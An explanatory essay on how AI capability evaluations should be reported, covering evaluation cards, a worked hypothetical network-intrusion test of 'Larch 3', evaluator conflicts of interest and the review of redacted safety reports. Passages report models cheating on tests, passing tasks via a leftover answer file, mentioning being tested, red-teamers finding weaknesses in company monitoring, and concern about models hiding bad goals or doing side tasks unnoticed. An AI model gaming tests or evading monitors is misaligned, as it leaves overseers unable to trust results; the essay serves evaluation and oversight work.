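Testers can mostly reconcile elicitation with a fixed plan by splitting the tasks into a tuning set and a final set. They can experiment on the tuning set to find out what brings out the model's best performance, then fix every setting before they open the final set. Surprises will still happen, as when METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often. Testers can then report the result under both the original rule and any new one.

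A developer can still get around preregistration by testing a model privately and then registering a plan whose outcome it already knows. This is easier than in medicine, where patients would remember taking part in a private trial. A developer could also register several plans and publish one result, unless the register is public and someone compares the number of plans with the number of published results. Preregistration also doesn't prevent a bad test, such as one with a tiny budget or a threshold that no current model would reach.

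### Where the standards agree and differ

Each list has a different scope. NIST announced a draft called NIST AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. It was apparently still a draft in July, when the International Network's guide linked to the initial version.

| Standard | Scope | Main contents | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
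| EvalCards, from Dhar and colleagues | Summary of one model's evaluations | Input and output types, languages, benchmarks, metrics, prompting, outside risk assessments | No set place for budget, number of tasks or uncertainty, apart from footnotes |
| Eval Factsheets, from Bordes and colleagues | Design of one evaluation | 27 items about the method | Results of particular models |
| STREAM, from McCaslin and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks in one report | 28 criteria, each with requirements for partial and full credit | Quality of the test itself |
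| NIST AI 800-2 draft, from NIST | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Voluntary practices for setting objectives, running tests, and analysing and reporting results | Other kinds of evaluation |
| Best-practice guide, from the International Network | Automated tests by third parties | Construct, elicitation, settings, judges, uncertainty, logs, signs of cheating and test awareness | Interpretation of results; tests of safeguards; issues specific to agents |
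| Minimum items, from ISED | Evaluations of all kinds | Intent, method, model specifications, limits including uncertainty, conflicts of interest | Specific fields for harness and budget |
| Reporting list, from OpenAI | Third-party tests of the most advanced models | Claim, tasks, system, budget, elicitation, validity checks | No separate item for confidence intervals, human baselines or conflicts of interest |

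All of these groups want readers to know what a test measures and how, but the length of their lists varies with their purpose. Dhar and colleagues want a summary that is easy to write and read, so they leave much of the detail to linked documents. ISED's five items are broad enough for almost any test, but a developer could satisfy them without giving a token limit. ISED also begins its guide with a slightly different list of five takeaways, which replaces conflicts of interest with advice on withholding sensitive details, so anyone who copied only the takeaways would omit conflicts of interest, an important item.

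A more substantial disagreement is about where the information should be. McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for what appears in the developer's own report. If the paper that introduced a benchmark includes a human baseline and the report leaves it out, the report doesn't meet the criteria on baselines. Dhar and colleagues instead encourage links to separate documents about each benchmark. Links save work, but they themselves complain about outdated links and evidence scattered across documents. For a test that supports a decision to release a potentially dangerous model, keeping the information in one document is worth the repetition.

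A card should also distinguish "we didn't do this", "we did it but won't publish it" and "this doesn't apply", because each would lead a reader to ask a different question. Dhar and colleagues, in the example they filled in for OLMo 2, use "N.A" ("not applicable") both for prompting methods with no reported score and for the missing metric for a safety test.

Guidance is still developing on AI agents and on human uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance at a task compared with existing tools such as internet search. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further work by the network, especially on agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments in November on a separate draft about uplift.

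### EvalEval Evaluation Cards and the decision not to grade

The EvalEval Evaluation Cards platform combines many of these fields with existing results. To choose the fields, Reuel and colleagues preregistered a review that narrowed 748 candidate papers to 52. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations, which the team organised under five stages: design, preparation, execution, later access and maintenance, and publication. The team also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists (12 people according to the main text, 10 according to the abstract).

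The team did not create platform fields for recommendations about decisions that are rarely published, such as pilot runs and changes halfway through a test. It intended preregistration systems to record these decisions instead. The platform has a field for a preregistration link, but it was empty throughout the collection.

Each score has a place in a five-level hierarchy: family, composite, benchmark, split, and metric. A family is a group of related benchmarks. A composite combines several benchmarks, as an overall index does, though not every benchmark belongs to one. A split is part of a benchmark, such as its Python questions. A warning applies to one model's result at one place in the hierarchy. If the token limit is missing for a model's Python score, for example, the platform flags that score and not every result from the benchmark.

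The platform then calculates four signals:

- Reproducibility shows whether the record contains the minimum settings for running the test again. These are the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, and the maximum output length. For agents, the harness, plan and limits must be there too.
- Completeness is the share of 28 documentation fields with an entry for a benchmark.
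- Provenance identifies who reported the result and lists known risks of the benchmark.
- Comparability flags differences of more than 5% between results from different setups or different organisations.

These signals are useful for raising questions, but they have limits. A result can pass the reproducibility check without any record of the hardware. The comparability signal does not account for sampling error, which can easily produce a gap of more than five points between two tests of 100 questions each.

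Readers can view the same records in two modes. In the default summary mode, a policy reader sees, for example, a plain-language note that nobody has documented how testers prompted the model. Research mode lists the missing settings. Offering both is sensible because, in the interviews, policy specialists asked for clear takeaways and technical evaluators wanted more detail about method.

Reuel and colleagues decided against letter grades, pass marks and rankings by completeness because they want to expose omissions without enforcing a standard, and even a partly filled card gives readers something to compare. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues do use scores, with an assessor awarding one point, half a point or nothing for each of 28 criteria. The criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and interpretation.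 Unusually, the last group includes questions about how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so most tests need to meet no more than 23.

Minimum requirements give a customer or regulator something definite to demand and make it harder to satisfy a standard with vague text. In drafting STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues replaced broad questions, such as how developers made a test, with more specific ones, such as what experience the question-writers had. They had five assessors try a late draft on two real reports, then adjusted the wording to improve consistency. But a total score can hide what matters, because a developer loses one point for leaving out the number of tasks and also one point for leaving out an example question. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that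 a report can also earn full marks for describing a terrible test, because STREAM covers only the quality of reporting.

Not grading makes sense for a platform that software fills in. A blank might mean that the developer withheld a setting or that the software never processed the document containing it, so a bad grade could blame the developer for something the software missed. However, the platform publishes a completeness score between 0 and 1 for each benchmark, and anyone could turn those scores into a ranking. Grading is much fairer in STREAM, because its assessors read one document from a known author. For safety claims, it is better to require a minimum level of disclosure and have a person check it, and to use the platform to find gaps across thousands of other results.

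### The Larch 3 card, completed

The developer of Larch 3 could have published the following card. It leaves out who ran the test and on what terms.

| Field | As published | Complete version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Below our level of concern" | Whether the model can break into a small company's network on its own. Under 20% would be strong evidence that it can't; 20% or more would require further tests |
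| Construct | "Network intrusion" | Getting from one employee's account to full control of a simulated network. Excludes tricking people into revealing passwords |
| Tasks | Not stated | 60 private tasks, with one redacted example |
| System and safeguards | "Larch 3" | Release version. Run A: safeguards on. Run B: safeguards off |
| Harness and tools | Not stated | Open-source harness, command line, standard security tools, no internet |
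| Budget and attempts | Not stated | One attempt per task. Run A: 2 million tokens. Run B: 20 million tokens, about $90 per attempt |
| Elicitation | Not stated | Run A: none. Run B: three weeks of tuning on 150 separate tasks |
| Scoring | Not stated | A program checks whether the model gained control; staff read every apparent success |
| Human baseline | Not stated | Six security professionals each tried ten tasks, with up to eight hours per task, and solved 39 of the 60 (65%) |
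| Result and 95% interval | 18% | Run A: 11 of 60, or 18% (11% to 30%). Run B: 21 of 60, or 35% (24% to 48%) |
| Validity checks | Not stated | Run A: 14 refusals, scored as failures. Run B: no refusals; three successes relied on a leftover answer file, so staff rescored them as failures. The model mentioned a test in nine runs |
| Limits | Not stated | No defenders on the network. Run B was still producing successes near its token limit, so 35% is a lower bound |
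| Expiry | Not stated | Retest if the model or its tools change, or if the cost per attempt halves |
| Preregistration | Not stated | Public plan, dated before both runs, containing both runs and the 20% threshold |

The original statement was accurate, but it described only run A. Larch 3 refused 14 tasks in that run and solved 24% of the 46 it attempted. Even if refusals count as failures, the interval extends well above the 20% threshold, so run A alone couldn't rule out the capability. In run B, the whole interval is above the threshold. At $90 an attempt, each solved task cost about $257. Larch 3 still performs well below the professionals, but under its developer's rule it needs further tests.

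Some of the standards would have revealed this more readily than others. The EvalCards format would have a row for the 18%, but the developer could omit run B without leaving a visible blank. OpenAI's list would require the developer to disclose the token limit and the state of the safeguards, which might make a reader wonder about results under other conditions. One of STREAM's criteria explicitly calls for results under alternative conditions, although its first version covers only chemical and biological tests. If the developer chose to conceal run B, the public plan is the only item on the card from which an outsider would know to ask for it.

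## What should a card say about the evaluator and the terms of the work?

Readers of the completed Larch 3 card still don't know who ran the test, who paid for it or who could have stopped its publication. Suppose the developer hires an outside firm, Alder Testing, to repeat run B, the one without safeguards. Alder reports that the model solved 11 of the 60 tasks, compared with 21 for the developer's own staff. That score would put Larch 3 back under its 20% threshold. A reader would want to know how hard Alder tried, and what it stood to lose by trying harder, before relying on the result.

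Staufer and colleagues proposed an audit card that includes these facts. Two of its six parts, scope and method, overlap with the fields in the Larch 3 card. The other four cover the people involved and the circumstances of the evaluation.

Auditor identity covers the testers' expertise, their experience with similar systems and their background. This information helps readers judge whether a low score reflects the model or the testers, since people who have never broken into a network will struggle to get a model to do it. Background can also reveal sympathies and blind spots. Testers may want privacy, so Staufer and colleagues would let a card describe the team in aggregate.

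A card should disclose the testers' access and resources, including what they could see and how much time, computing power and staff they had. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the answers, while white-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings. The card should also list anything the developer withheld and any planned test that the team dropped. Nearly all of these limits make testers less likely to find dangerous capabilities.

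Integrity covers how the developer selected the auditors, what it paid them, what the contract forbade and what other ties existed. An auditor may go easy on a client, but a developer can also get a favourable report from honest auditors by hiring several and publishing only the report it likes, a practice known as opinion shopping. Suppose a model has a dangerous skill and each auditor has a 30% chance of missing it. If five auditors work independently, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A card should therefore state how many auditors the developer hired and name the one it quotes.

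Disclosure about review covers who checked the methods and the report, how they were connected to the auditors and the developer, and what changed as a result. Readers can then judge whether errors went uncorrected or whether someone with a stake in the results softened the conclusions. Staufer and colleagues scored existing reports only on the quality of their reporting, as STREAM does, so a report that disclosed and justified having no review would have earned full marks.

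### What an evaluator stands to gain

An evaluator that charges fees wants its clients to hire it again. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. In their account, Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Many AI evaluators are small, so one developer's repeat business could easily determine whether they survive.

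Evaluators that refuse fees may still accept free model credits, which can be worth as much as a fee when runs are expensive. ARC Prize's set of runs on GPT-6 Astra, for example, cost $360,000. The dollar value of early access to unreleased models is harder to estimate. An evaluator that loses early access can test a model only after the developer has decided to release it, when the findings matter less. The developer can put pressure on the evaluator without making a threat, because both know that access is voluntary.

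Individual testers have interests of their own. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time, so a former employee may still profit from the company's success. Others may hope to work there. But banning everyone with a past connection would exclude many qualified testers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

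A card should name the evaluator's donors as well as its ties to developers, because donors might also prefer certain findings. A donor might prefer reassuring findings because they own shares in an AI company, or alarming ones because they believe that AI could destroy humanity. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, because many of its members have shared staff and funders. The paper traces much of the money to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has spent heavily on AI risk.

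### What the contract allows

"Third-party tested" can describe several arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes assessors who check a developer's existing tests, others who apply their own methods, and specialists who help the developer's staff design new tests. Someone who reruns the developer's tests can find mistakes in them but is likely to miss whatever those tests leave out. A card should therefore state who chose the tasks and who could add more.

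Time is often the tightest limit on an evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four business days, NPR reports. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

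Most developers also require confidentiality. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to honour confidentiality agreements and to receive only the minimum information necessary. Limiting information is sensible for instructions on making a pathogen, but this rule lets the developer decide what is necessary. The card should describe what the agreement covers and, in particular, whether the evaluator may disclose the agreement itself.

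A developer may also have a right to review the text. It might use that right to correct a factual error, remove a dangerous detail or rewrite the conclusions, but only rewriting the conclusions destroys the evaluator's independence. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*, which sets out terms for a paid assessment of AI systems on clinical scenarios, lets the applicant supply factual corrections but gives it no control over the ratings or conclusions.

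Finally, the card should disclose whether the contract guaranteed publication, and by when. If the developer could decide whether to publish after seeing the results, the public will mostly see reports the developer was willing to publish. A right to delay can do nearly as much damage, because a report published a month after a model's release cannot influence the decision to release it.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

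FrontierMath shows what can happen when the contract keeps these facts secret. In November 2024, the nonprofit research organisation Epoch AI announced this benchmark of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and the best models at the time solved under 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark's creation.

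Few people noticed until January 2025, when a user of the forum LessWrong wrote that Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding, or OpenAI's access to the data, until around o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

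OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. He also mentioned a holdout set, problems kept from OpenAI so that Epoch could test models independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that the set was still being developed and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% score, though he personally believed it was genuine.

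Later that month, Epoch published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, but for a holdout set of 50 problems it would receive only the statements. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such arrangements publicly.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and the set of problems had changed. But in December, when the score was news, a suspicious reader could not have ruled out such training, and most readers didn't know of any reason for suspicion.

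A card could have stated in four lines that OpenAI paid for the test, owned the problems, could see the answers and had promised orally not to train on them. Readers would then have had an obvious reason to ask for a holdout set, which did not yet exist, although the disclosure would not have made the 25% score false. Epoch's contract forbade it to disclose these facts, so a rule that evaluators must disclose conflicts is useless unless it also forbids them to sign such a clause.

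### METR's terms, and the alternatives

METR says it does not accept compensation for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free use of products and work on nonpublic models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It said it otherwise takes no payment from the companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. Its new conflict-of-interest policy weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias.

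METR's list of evaluations gives some idea of how much it depends on developers for access. METR labels 12 of the 15 entries as partnerships with a developer. The other three had no company involvement and cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers publish the weights so anyone can run the models. METR has partnered with five companies on risk assessments, so it does not depend on any single one. But if several withdrew access at once, it would have little left to test before release.

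Developers' rights to review METR's reports before publication have varied. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of the other reports on its website. OpenAI may not have changed anything substantive, but readers had good reason to want to know about its right of approval, because that is stronger than a right to correct facts.

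Paid evaluators can adopt many of the same protections. UMass Chan Medical School charges a fee that does not depend on a favourable result, and it locks its scenarios and scoring criteria before seeing any of the system's answers. Locking the criteria first prevents a conflicted assessor from adjusting the marking to suit the client, which disclosure would not do.

Accenture, a large commercial consultancy, is a more worrying case. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would evaluate Anthropic from inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. NPR found that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, and that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, judging a client while profiting from other work for it. Nothing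 suggests that Accenture has been lenient with Anthropic, but an evaluator that promotes a company's products has a reason to want them to look safe.

Government institutes do not rely on fees or donors. British taxpayers fund AISI, so no developer can threaten its budget. It still depends on voluntary agreements to test models before release. The British government also has its own interests, since it has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services. Public funding does not guarantee openness. Staufer and colleagues scored three AISI reports and three METR reports, all from early 2025 or before, and found no information in any of them on how the evaluators were selected or paid, or what conflicts of interest they had.

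### AEF-1

The most specific standard for such disclosures is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators had a large part in writing the rules they would have to follow.

Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts. The checklist includes questions about shares and about staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. According to NPR, the standard also says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Without that benchmark, a reader might have thought SecureBio's four days was normal.

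Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has many gaps. The employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses people who recently left a developer or have an offer from one. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The accurate checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". His source appears to be METR's own disclosures, so METR did tell readers, but another evaluator could have stayed silent and still answered every question truthfully.

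He also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't bar a competitor from doing so. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small, passive stake probably does little harm, but the objection to outright control by a competitor is hard to answer.

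The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked more of embedded evaluators. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), rules out ownership or governance by AI companies, payment that depends on the findings, and other significant business with the companies. Accenture would probably fail that last condition. The letter also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about the terms of their work. It has no legal force, and neither does AEF-1, which evaluators adopt voluntarily.

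### When disclosure makes advice worse

A conflict statement is supposed to let readers discount a biased evaluator's claims. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they could see only briefly and from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined the jars more closely. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was high. In one group, the estimators knew that their adviser would profit from a high guess, and in another they did not know this.

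Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about this conflict of interest and about $24 when they did, so disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they ended up worse off than those who didn't know.

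The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect others to discount what they say, or because they feel that a warning frees them from the duty to be fair. The same team found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Other experiments have given different results. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) states its finding in its title. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang found that disclosure reduced bias when people could punish a self-interested adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid having one, so that they would have nothing to disclose.

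Unlike a stranger who gives advice about a jar of coins, an AI evaluator publishes its methods, works for years under its own name and has expert critics, all of which should restrain exaggeration. Declaring some free credits probably won't lead it to inflate a score by 20%. Readers' failure to discount enough for a declared interest is more likely to carry over. A reader who learns that METR receives free tokens doesn't know how many hours to add to or subtract from a time horizon, and will most likely leave the number alone.

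### What to disclose and what to bar

The experiments support disclosure when someone can act on it, or when an evaluator would rather give up an interest than disclose it. They give little reason to think that disclosure cancels the effect of an interest the evaluator keeps. An evaluator should therefore avoid the conflicts it easily can, and disclose those that would be difficult or impossible to remove, such as a shared professional past in a field with few experts.

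According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology let a panel member with a relevant tie discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. An evaluator could similarly let a former employee of the developer help build the tasks but not score the answers or write the conclusions.

| Interest or term | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, free credits or repeat business | Disclose the amounts and the share of income | Testing costs money, and the share of income shows how much the evaluator depends on the client |
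| Donors with a stake in AI | Disclose | Evaluators have few other sources of money |
| Past job at the developer | Disclose with dates; bar recent leavers from scoring | Skilled testers are scarce |
| Shares in the developer or a competitor | Bar for anyone who scores or writes conclusions | The evaluator can assign someone else |
| Job talks with the developer | Bar from the project | The reward is close and depends on the developer's goodwill |
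| Pay that depends on the findings | Bar | A fixed fee costs no more |
| Control by the developer or a competitor | Bar | Readers cannot tell how far it shaped the result |
| Developer's veto over conclusions or publication | Bar | It turns the report into the developer's own |
| Secrecy about funding or access | Bar | It prevents every other disclosure |

An evaluator can't give up early access without losing the chance to test before release, and disclosing it doesn't change the incentive it creates. Evaluators will depend on developers as long as developers decide who gets access, which is a problem for whoever sets the rules on choosing and paying evaluators.

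Alder's statement for its test of Larch 3 could be short. The sixth line would probably explain much of the gap between Alder's 11 successes and the developer's 21, since the developer's staff had spent three weeks tuning.

> Alder Testing, a commercial firm, evaluated Larch 3 for its developer. The developer also hired one other evaluator, which has not published a report. The developer paid us a fixed fee of $60,000 and supplied model credits worth $5,400, neither of which depended on our findings. It provided 22% of our income last year. No AI company owns or controls any part of Alder. One of our four testers left the developer 14 months ago. She helped set up the harness but did not score results or write conclusions. No tester owns shares in the developer or a competitor, or has discussed a job with either in the past year. The developer chose the 60 tasks. We asked for 20 working days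 and got five. We tested with safeguards off and had no time for tuning. The developer read our draft, corrected two facts and removed one task description. It had no right to change our conclusions or delay the report. Our contract, agreed before we began, guaranteed publication. The developer alone decides whether we may test its next model.

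## What may be withheld, and how can it still be checked?

Alder's report on Larch 3 is missing one task description, which the developer removed. The description might have explained how to break into widely used software, or it might have shown that the task was trivially easy. Readers of the published report can't tell which. Publishing the description would answer the question, but if it was dangerous, that would also do the harm the developer wanted to prevent. So someone outside the company has to read the withheld material and tell the public enough about it for them to judge the rest of the report.

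### Good reasons for secrecy, and how developers can abuse them

ISED describes three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: dangerous content, methods of attack, and test questions that could end up in training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) adds several that matter to developers, mainly trade secrets and private data. These are all legitimate reasons to withhold information, but a developer could use any of them to hide something embarrassing.

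| Reason | Harm from publishing | How a developer could abuse it | What to publish instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | A test about weapons may contain the answers | Call a whole test hazardous when its questions were just poor | How the authors made and checked the test, with harmless invented examples |
| Methods of attack | Readers could copy them | Hide that an amateur defeated the safeguards in an hour | How often the attack worked, and the time and skill it took |
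| Test questions | Developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident | Hide wrong answers in the marking key | Retired questions, and the error rate that an outside checker found |
| Trade secrets | Competitors could copy expensive research | Hide that the tested model differs from the one on sale | A version number that reveals nothing about the design |
| Privacy | Strangers could read users' conversations | Hide training data that the company had no right to use | Counts and categories, without the text |

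Trade secrets are the hardest to judge from outside, because almost any fact about a model could help a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so these secrets can be valuable. They also point out that a developer may want to hide which version it is testing. It could give evaluators a cautious version and sell customers a more useful one. A version number would let readers match a score to a product, but someone would still have to check that the developer attached the number to the right model.

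Withholding a few test questions does little to prevent contamination. ISED warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar training material, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share of a test, though how large is still debated.

### Who gets to see what

ISED recommends different levels of detail for three audiences. The public gets what it needs to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, can see more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it. For example, if Alder found a way round Larch 3's safeguards, it could publish the success rate, give the method to a government institute, and give the developer both the method and every transcript.

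The order has to change for test questions, because the developer is best able to train on them. Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of mutual privacy and define it with sets. Let P_M be the information the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information the evaluator needs from the owner. If P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep private. P_E and R_M are the equivalent sets in the other direction, and the problem is mutual if P_E ∩ R_M is not empty either.

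Alder might need Larch 3's training data to check for contamination, while the developer might want Alder's questions to investigate a surprising score. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most work on access has focused on the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluator's.

Whoever removes material should mark the place and state what kind of material it was, who wanted it removed and why, whether any outsider has read it, and whether the removal affects a conclusion. Alder could have written: "The developer removed one of the 60 task descriptions because it identifies an unrepaired flaw in commercial software. A government institute has read it. The removal does not affect any score." This would help an attacker very little, and a sceptical reader could ask the institute about the missing description.

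An evaluator can easily state what it left out of a report and whether the omissions affected its conclusions. METR did this for its report on GPT-5, which OpenAI had to approve before publication. When a reader asked what was missing, Lucas Sato of METR listed details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and said that none of these omissions had affected the conclusions or tone.

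The terms were looser for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which companies shared non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without public notice. This is worse than a redaction because it leaves no gap for readers to notice. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

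### Four claims and the evidence for them

The evidence a checker needs depends on the claim, and some claims are much easier to check than others. Suppose Larch 3's developer adds four sentences to its card.

**"In run B, Larch 3 solved 21 of the 60 tasks."** This claim is about a completed run, so a checker can verify it from the transcripts without access to the model. A transcript is the record of what the model wrote and did during one attempt. The checker applies the scoring rule to all 60 transcripts and counts the successes. Reading the transcripts matters because a list of passes and fails would not have revealed the three successes that relied on a leftover answer file.

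**"Larch 3 can solve about 35% of tasks like these."** To check this claim, the checker has to run the test again, preferably with new tasks of the same kind. An honest rerun will rarely give exactly the same score. If Larch 3 had a 35% chance on every task, two runs of 60 tasks would differ by ten or more successes about 7% of the time. Alder recorded 11 successes, ten fewer than the developer's 21. Because real tasks vary in difficulty, chance would produce such a gap on the same 60 tasks even less often, so Alder's lack of tuning time is a better explanation.

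A rerun also needs the same model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) recommends that evaluators keep access to a model after its developer has replaced it. Otherwise the developer could blame any difference in results on the update.

**"A monitoring system watches Larch 3 inside the company, and staff investigate every alert."** To verify this claim, a checker needs the system's logs and interviews with the people who handle alerts, because rerunning a benchmark would not test it. The checker can pick some alerts at random and ask whoever closed each one what they did about it. The checker should choose the interviewees, or the company may offer only its most diligent staff.

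Logs and interviews can show that a safeguard is running, but finding out what it misses requires someone to try to get past it. According to METR's list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks doing this to part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. Before these tests, both companies could truthfully have said that they had monitoring in operation, despite these weaknesses.

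Transcripts of the published runs can't verify the claim "We ran no other tests of network intrusion," because they wouldn't include any unpublished runs. The checker needs complete records of every test job and a second source to compare them with, such as the bills for computing power.

Checking a random sample of jobs can reveal widespread omissions but can easily miss a single one. If 3% of the jobs on the bill were missing from the developer's list, a sample of 100 would fail to catch any of them only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). But a developer might need to omit only one job to hide a bad result. If there were 1,000 jobs, a sample of 100 would miss that one 90% of the time, so the checker would have to compare them all. Even then, a test on a contractor's computers wouldn't appear in either record.

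The developer could make a narrower claim that someone can check, such as "Alder compared all our computing jobs from March to June with our bills and found no other runs of this test." Without such a check, readers should treat "no other tests" as an unverified claim.

### A reviewer who reads the full text

The most practical way to check redactions is to let an outsider read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document. The reviewer judges whether each stated reason for a redaction is accurate and whether the missing text would change a reader's mind, then publishes a verdict without revealing the redacted material.

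METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of how withheld material can still be checked. Anthropic had assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It gave METR the full report, including five passages cut from the public version, and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

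METR judged the redactions by their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they mattered to any of its disagreements with the report. In footnotes, Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property and the fifth to public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive information of another kind, and thought the fifth footnote should also have mentioned operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic's interests without helping the public much, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

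METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but not with all the reasoning. METR was uncertain whether Anthropic's tests would have caught a model that was hiding bad goals. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what the model could do alone was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new abilities. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Access to the withheld passages had little effect on METR's conclusions.

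The private correspondence was more revealing. Anthropic had published results from a test of how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, but told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic's report left this information out, and METR did not assess whether it should have been included.

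A redaction review therefore misses any awkward facts that a developer left out of the document from the start, because it covers only passages that someone wrote and then removed. Reviewers can find such facts only by asking questions, as METR did here. A report can also be weak even if nothing is redacted. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated research (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). There were no specific redactions to assess, but METR did not think the analysis adequately supported its conclusion.

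Redactions mattered much more in METR's November 2026 study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews, and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled in a year. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates. In its summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR acknowledged that the redacted material included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

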